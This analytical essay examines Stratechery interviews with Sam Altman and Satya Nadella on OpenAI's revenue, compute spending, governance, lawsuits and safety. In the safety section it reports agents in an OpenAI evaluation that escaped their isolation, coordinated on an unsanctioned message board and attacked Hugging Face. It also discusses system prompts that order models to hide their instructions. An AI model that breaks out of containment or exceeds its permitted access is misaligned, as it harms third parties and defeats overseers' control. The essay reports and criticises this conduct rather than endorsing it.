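At an annual pace of $2 billion, OpenAI earns about $2.11 from each nonpaying user, a sixth of the $12.63 it needs. Earning $12.63 would take about 210 ads a year per user, or four a week, at $60 per thousand views, and about 505, or nearly ten a week, at $25. The required revenue per nonpaying user rises quickly with the share of people who subscribe. If 10 percent paid, OpenAI would need $26.67 from each of the others.

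Thompson was right that OpenAI would turn to advertising, and the business has grown quickly. But even at the Cyber Monday pace, ads supply only about 6 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, so there is not yet good evidence that OpenAI lost much by waiting. ChatGPT still had more than a billion weekly users six months after ads arrived, so there is little sign that they have driven people away, though trust could erode more slowly than that.

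Commerce, which Altman had preferred to ads, has gone worse than advertising. Instant Checkout, which was new when Thompson interviewed Altman in October 2025, let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Thompson pointed out that some social networks had dropped similar features because shoppers were less likely to complete a purchase. Altman thought the feature was better for everyone as long as merchants kept their direct relationship with customers, but he acknowledged that "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned." In March 2026 OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout and let merchants use their own checkouts.

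OpenAI also announced that month that it was closing Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI videos, about six months after launch. Thompson had dismissed the app before it became a hit. "I was totally wrong," he told Altman in October. Altman was delighted that more than 30 percent of active users were making videos in the first few days, when on most networks hardly anyone creates anything. But he said many people were making funny clips to send to three friends, and "there is no ad model that can support the cost" of that. He thought some users would have to pay for each video.

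### Who pays for the computers

Sora's costs were small compared with the cost of OpenAI's data centers. In the weeks before the October 2025 interview, OpenAI had announced deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, Samsung and others, and the Financial Times had put their total value at about a trillion dollars. When Thompson asked who would pay, Altman said, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it."

Thompson said that OpenAI's partners would have to borrow in the meantime, and asked whether OpenAI was in effect acting as their guarantor. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI was working on ways to help finance construction "ahead of revenue." He called the buildout a bet on the scale of the whole company. He also said he was more naturally an investor than an operator, and that picking startups for years had taught him how to allocate money when a few bets might grow enormously. That experience is less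 reassuring than he made it sound, because a startup investor can lose only what he puts in, while a company that signs long contracts for computing power may owe the money even if customers don't come.

OpenAI's computing plans have grown since. In February 2026, it gave investors a spending target of about $600 billion, which it raised to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Between the two, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a figure of $750 billion. The $856 billion covers spending through 2030, when OpenAI expects to have burned through $278 billion in cash while its revenue rises tenfold, according to *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026).

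Those two totals provide a check on Altman's answer. If OpenAI spends $856 billion on computing and burns $278 billion, the remaining $578 billion, about two-thirds of the computing bill, has to come from revenue left over after its other costs. So even in OpenAI's own projections, revenue pays for most but not all of the computing by 2030, and investors or lenders have to cover the rest.

OpenAI's contractual commitments are smaller. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, totaled its disclosed deals at $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The largest are with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), usually over five to eight years. OpenAI pays as the capacity comes online, so delays or cancellations would lower the bill. If everything goes to plan, yearly payments will peak at $184 billion in 2031.

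That peak is nearly four times OpenAI's current annualized revenue of about $50 billion. After growth of 50 percent between the second and third quarters, the figure is roughly the same as it was two months ago and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. It is also a generous measure because, as Landymore explains, it combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products over a year. The company declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation. OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion for the whole of 2026.

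A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years of spending at this year's rate. But it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, and it plans to go public in 2027. Two flat months do not mean that a plan running to 2030 will fail, though OpenAI can't have many more without putting the plan at risk.

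### The model and its harness

If models become commodities, OpenAI will find it hard to charge enough to cover its computing costs. In April 2026 Altman told Thompson that he no longer thought of a model and its harness as entirely separable, which is a reason to think models might not become commodities. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did something amazing for him, he couldn't tell whether the model or the harness was responsible.

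OpenAI once treated tool-calling, a model's ability to use other software, as separate from training, but over time it trained more of that ability into the model. He expected the same to happen with the harness, the software around the model. At present OpenAI fits the model and harness together in the later stages of training and through the instructions it gives the model. If he is right, a company that wants to replace OpenAI's model will also have to replace much of the surrounding software or accept worse results.

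Bedrock Managed Agents, the product Altman was launching with Amazon, relies on this idea. It runs OpenAI's models as agents inside a customer's protected part of Amazon's cloud, where the agents can have memory, an identity and permission to use particular data. Garman said customers had been assembling these pieces themselves. Altman compared this to running a startup before the cloud, and said nobody could get some things to work reliably that way. Amazon also had a stake in OpenAI's success. In February it had agreed to invest $50 billion in the company, as OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

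The launch only partly supported Thompson's theory that profit would come from integrating the model and the harness. Amazon and OpenAI built this harness together, partly from tools that Amazon also offers for use with other companies' models, so a single company evidently doesn't have to make both. Altman could also still distinguish the model's contribution from the harness's. OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 needed far fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to reach the same answer. When Thompson asked whether the model or the harness was responsible, Altman said, "That's mostly model, it's a little bit harness."

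Another of Altman's remarks may matter more for prices. He said he was surprised by how much of the demand was for the very best models, when people could have used older ones for less money. In 2025 he had excluded leading-edge models from his prediction about commodities. If most customers want those models, the prediction leaves out much of the market.

Nadella argued the opposite in June 2026. Microsoft uses the same harness for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, as for its office and security products. Nadella told Stratechery that this harness could run models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. He wanted each customer to write private tests of the work it cared about, try several models on them and switch to whichever did best. He said an agent for the food company Land O'Lakes delivered the same result after Microsoft replaced its model with one a hundredth of the size.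 He said everyone would look for savings like that now that customers pay for what they use.

Thompson had heard that switching models was "not quite as easy as you might think." His main counterexample was Copilot Cowork, an office agent that Microsoft had built with Anthropic and was using to sell its most expensive Microsoft 365 subscription. He suspected that it worked because Anthropic's model and harness came as a package. Nadella disagreed and said that the Cowork he was using already ran mostly on GPT. Thompson accepted that he was misinformed, then quoted Microsoft's announcement about working closely with Anthropic. Nadella said that was only how the product had started.

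Thompson may have conceded too soon, since he later found no documentation for what Nadella had described. That could be because Nadella was using a version that customers didn't have yet, in which case Microsoft could swap the models but its customers could not. Nadella also said that Microsoft trains its own MAI models in its own harness by default, which is strange if it makes no difference which model goes with which harness.

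## Who controls OpenAI, and what Thompson asked about safety

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, at least on paper. Thompson approached this in March 2025 by asking Altman for his own motive, "the Sam Altman reason." He said people had attributed many motives to OpenAI over the years, including safety, openness and the good of humanity, but he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" who had been willing to give up one of the most coveted jobs in Silicon Valley to build a transformative technology.

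Altman said building AGI and making it "a net good force in the world" would be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could ever do. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's structure and plans had been "some good and some bad," but its mission of building beneficial AGI and distributing it widely had stayed the same.

Thompson then turned to 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model, set up a for-profit arm and raised money from Microsoft. He thought these steps violated OpenAI's original vision in some sense, but he struggled to see how they conflicted with Altman's own. Altman said holding back GPT-2 and raising money were quite different decisions. He said OpenAI raised the money because it had worked out scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computing power and data, and it needed a structure that would let it pay for the computers.

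### The nonprofit as a millstone

Thompson asked why OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and whether there were reasons beyond altruism and competing with Google for recruits. Altman said the founders had planned to publish research papers and "literally had no idea" that OpenAI would become a company. Thompson suggested that the nonprofit was now "a millstone around the company's neck" and asked whether Altman would do it differently. "Of course we would have set it up differently," Altman said. He attributed the choice to the "dumb mistakes" that people make at the forefront of innovation.

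His answer leaves out one of the founders' reasons for making OpenAI a nonprofit. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), they were worried about any one person or for-profit company controlling AI. If OpenAI was a nonprofit only because it had nothing to sell, it could sensibly change once it had a product, but a successful product made the nonprofit more important if the aim was to keep AI out of one company's control. By 2017, the founders had already changed their minds and were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers.

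Thompson treated the nonprofit as a burden on the business when he called it a millstone. OpenAI was trying to remove that burden at the time. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing OpenAI's restructuring for at least five months, and the company's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Thompson did not ask Altman about the proposal.

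### The board fires Altman

The nonprofit's board had already tried to use its power over the company. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

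The board had the right to fire its chief executive, but it could not enforce the decision when the staff and the company's main investor opposed it. Thompson did not ask Altman about the firing in either 2025 interview, though in March he alluded to the turmoil.

### The 2025 conversion

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Foundation held only about 26 percent of the shares when the deal closed, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation controls the corporation through its right to appoint and remove directors.

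OpenAI had not planned to leave the nonprofit in charge, but it changed its proposal after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Jennings wanted to ensure that the pursuit of profit would not dilute OpenAI's safety mission, that the nonprofit would keep control, and that the deal would treat the nonprofit fairly, according to *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. California's separate agreement with OpenAI also kept the nonprofit in control (California Attorney General, 2025).

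The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware required the nonprofit's board to keep a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops its technology and can stop a product's release. Delaware also required the nonprofit's board to include, within a year, at least two people who did not sit on the corporation's board.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. OpenAI replied to such criticism that the nonprofit remained in charge and now owned a stake worth about $130 billion, which it could spend on its mission. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, also defended the deal, arguing in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that it kept a nonprofit in control while giving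 the company the flexibility to compete.

Weissman overstated his case slightly, since firing the chief executive was an attempt to impose something. But the attempt failed, which supports his larger point. The overlap between the boards is another weakness, because if the same people sit on both, they can remove the corporation's directors only by removing themselves. Two separate directors can object and ask awkward questions, but they cannot outvote the rest. The safety committee's power is probably easier to use, because it can block one product without starting another fight over who runs the company.

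### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to undo much of this in court. He had left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control of the planned for-profit arm. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and profiting from it. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

Musk's lawyers argued at trial that OpenAI had reduced the nonprofit to a "shell" by moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit arm. They said the company had abandoned its commitments to safety and open source after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, that his donations came without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

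After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

Musk promised to appeal, complaining that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality," according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Although the verdict protects OpenAI's structure, he is right that neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. But Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle on appeal, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the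 jury's answer.

### Was the early caution quaint?

When Thompson asked about safety in March 2025, he mostly argued for worrying less. One of his questions was about GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 without releasing the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce convincing fake text. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Thompson said those concerns now seemed "quaint" and asked what purpose being "precious" about releases still served.

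Altman said GPT-2 had probably been totally safe, but OpenAI didn't know that then and wanted society to come along with it. He regretted some of the language, which he could see had come across as hype and fearmongering. He agreed that OpenAI had been too conservative in the past, but still thought there could be big risks in the future, and said a little caution "when you don't know is not a terrible thing."

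Altman had the better argument. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019, and waiting delayed the full release by only nine months. GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence about the risks of a far more capable model.

Thompson also suggested that it was too late to contain capable models, since they were spreading anyway. Altman agreed that AI would "diffuse everywhere" and said "who cares?" about whether it was OpenAI's model or somebody else's that did something bad. He continued, "But I don't know," and added, "I'd still like us to be as responsible an actor as we can be."

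The first half of that answer makes sense if several companies have equally capable models, because the harm will happen even if one of them holds back. It makes less sense when OpenAI is ahead, because waiting then gives other people time to prepare, even if a rival catches up a few months later.

OpenAI's own models did cause harm in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by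 building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim yet.

The incident makes caution look much less quaint, though this is a different kind of caution from the GPT-2 decision. Because the attack happened in a test, OpenAI needed better isolation inside its own systems, and withholding a product from the public would not have prevented it.

### Models that anyone can download

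Just before he called the GPT-2 concerns quaint, Thompson made a more practical case for openness. OpenAI had told the US government it was concerned about companies building on DeepSeek's freely available models. If that was a real problem, Thompson asked, wasn't the solution for OpenAI to make its own models freely available? "Yeah, I think we should do that," Altman said. When Thompson kept asking and suggested this might be a chance to return to OpenAI's original mission, Altman protested that he was giving as big a hint as he could.

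OpenAI followed through in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models since GPT-2 that anyone could download and modify. Before releasing them, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. The test was a good use of the caution Thompson had questioned, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

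Nadella had described another difficulty in May 2024, though he was talking about Windows. He told Stratechery there was "no way to deliver safety" on the latest models without classifiers, programs that screen for misuse and keep learning from attacks made in the past hour. He said these had to run in the cloud, and compared them to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, which is not much use offline. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without its maker's classifiers, so on Nadella's account such models lose one of their main protections.

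Later in the same interview, Nadella called AI safety "super important" because the computing power used for AI was doubling perhaps every six months and new abilities could emerge unexpectedly. He wanted to use those abilities for good while keeping safety in mind. Thompson was out of time and did not ask how Microsoft would do both, or what it would do if the two goals conflicted.

### Rules for frontier models

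Thompson told Altman in March 2025 that some skeptics, himself included, suspected OpenAI of asking for regulation to "pull up the ladder" and keep new rivals out. He asked whether that suspicion was unfair. He also asked whether it would be enough for the federal government to ban state restrictions on AI and declare that training on copyrighted material was fair use.

Altman said OpenAI had mostly asked for a safety testing standard for the most advanced models, which would have applied to OpenAI, Google and "a tiny number of other people." He still thought this was good policy, but he worried about regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own benefit, and did not expect such a standard to become law. He found that "a little bit scary" but thought things would probably be fine, since "not that many people want to destroy the world." This is not very comforting, because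 a system can do harm that nobody intended. On Thompson's second question, Altman said it would be very good to settle fair use and avoid a "crazy complex set of differing regulations" from the states.

The states have regulated anyway. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

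Altman's forecast was therefore about half right for the United States. Lawmakers imposed safety rules on a small group of frontier developers, which he had considered unlikely. But the state rules mainly require companies to disclose their own safety plans and report what goes wrong. He had wanted something closer to a common test that a model must pass before release, which the rules do not set.

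He also still faces differing state laws. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting an incident, and no federal ban has stopped New York from opening registration for developers. A company as large as OpenAI can cope by following the strictest rule everywhere. The fines are small for OpenAI. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue at OpenAI's current annualized rate of about $50 billion.

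New York's revenue threshold also weakens Thompson's suspicion that regulation would shut out newcomers. Startups with less than $500 million in sales are exempt, so the rule falls on OpenAI and its largest rivals. Thompson's concern would be justified if lawmakers extended the same duties to small companies, but Altman said he opposed that.

### Teaching a model to keep secrets

Thompson's best safety question was about the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. Users who extract these instructions often find orders not to reveal them. For anyone concerned with safety and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people actually want), he asked, "isn't teaching AIs to lie a very big problem?"

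Altman said "Yeah," then talked about xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had been instructed not to say bad things about Musk. Altman called this stupid and embarrassing, but he felt a little sorry for xAI because the model was only trying to follow its instructions. Thompson agreed that the model was "very earnest," and they moved on.

Altman never addressed whether OpenAI should give its own models such orders. A model can keep its instructions secret without lying if it acknowledges that they exist and declines to repeat them. If a company trains or tells the model to deny that it has instructions, users have less reason to believe its other answers about itself. Thompson could have asked Altman which approach OpenAI took.

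Thompson also complained about chatbots that lecture their users. He liked Grok because he never felt it was about to scold him, and asked whether OpenAI could go further in letting "users be adults." Altman said OpenAI had been "really bad" about this but had improved. That is a reasonable consumer complaint, but a company can stop its chatbot from moralizing without relaxing its precautions against dangerous uses.

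### The neglected benefits

Thompson had explained his impatience with safety talk in his May 2024 conversation with Kevin Scott. Scott described how AI might help older people in rural places like Gladys, Virginia, where few doctors want to move. His mother had been seriously ill the previous fall, and he thought she would have fared much worse if he hadn't intervened. He wanted AI to help people who had no son to intervene for them, but he added that none of this meant ignoring the risks.

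Thompson replied that people in their circles gave "insufficient thought" to the upsides, mentioning the good things AI could do and then feeling obliged to add something about safety. He wanted them to stop and talk through the benefits. This is a fair criticism of conversations that mention a cure for disease only in passing, but Scott's example also shows why the risks matter. A patient who relies on AI because no doctor is available has nobody nearby to catch its mistakes.

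Scott offered the printing press as a comparison, saying it caused a century of turmoil before people took books for granted. Thompson brought up the wars and the Reformation. The eventual benefits would have been little consolation to people living through that century.

Earlier, Thompson had asked why AI would remain a tool and not become more autonomous. Scott replied that computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but people still prefer to watch other people play. He did not think AI was "going to take over anything." His answer was about what audiences enjoy, and it does not show that companies will be able to control autonomous systems. Companies have since built such systems because customers want work done without a person watching.

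### What Thompson did not ask

Thompson interviewed Altman on October 7, 2025, the day after DevDay. OpenAI gave California notice of its restructuring on October 10 and 13, and the deal closed on October 28. Thompson did not ask about the restructuring or safety. The closest he came in Stratechery was asking about copyright. OpenAI had let users make videos of characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob, then quickly restricted this, and Thompson asked whether this had vindicated "Move fast and break things." Altman said no, and that OpenAI had talked to many rights holders before the launch.

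By April 2026 the discussion had turned to agents in the workplace, and security came up as a practical matter. Altman wondered whether an employee's agent should use the employee's account or have its own. He thought it might need to log in as the employee while identifying itself as an agent, and said software had no good way to handle this yet. Matt Garman of AWS told Stratechery that customers feared a "company-ending event." He called these "solvable problems" and pointed to the limits Amazon's cloud could put on agents.

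Those are useful precautions, but Thompson did not ask what would happen if an agent tried to get around them. Three months later, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did that, although in a research evaluation rather than in Amazon's product.

Near the end of his June 2026 Stratechery interview with Nadella, Thompson asked why Microsoft didn't just pay people who lived near its data centers. Nadella was open to the idea and said the industry needed public permission to build. He was talking about how glorious the industry was when Thompson interrupted, "What about the you're going to lose your job part?" Nadella said this was the problem with the industry's "self-obsession." Thompson ended the interview after Nadella added that nobody would want a company to succeed if it wasn't creating opportunity.

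Thompson had good reasons not to spend half an interview on catastrophe. He covers business and had told readers so, he had little time, and plenty of other interviewers ask Altman whether AI will destroy the world. But he had little reason to skip the conversion, which determined who could replace OpenAI's directors and block its products. Those are business questions, and few interviewers were better placed to ask them.

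The defense is also weaker for March 2025, when Thompson did discuss safety. In nearly all his questions, he pushed Altman toward releasing more and worrying less, and Altman had to make the case for caution himself. The stakes also seem oddly small in that conversation, in which Altman says he wants to build AGI and the two men discuss whether it should come with ads. If OpenAI succeeds, a failure to control its systems could matter far more than whether it charges a 2 percent shopping fee.

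The economist Tyler Cowen covered both business and safety when he interviewed Altman before a live audience, ten days after Thompson's interview, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. They discussed commerce, the energy supply for chips, and why Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI deliberately taking over. Accidental persuasion is an awkward prospect for a company considering ads, so Thompson could have asked about it without leaving his usual subject.
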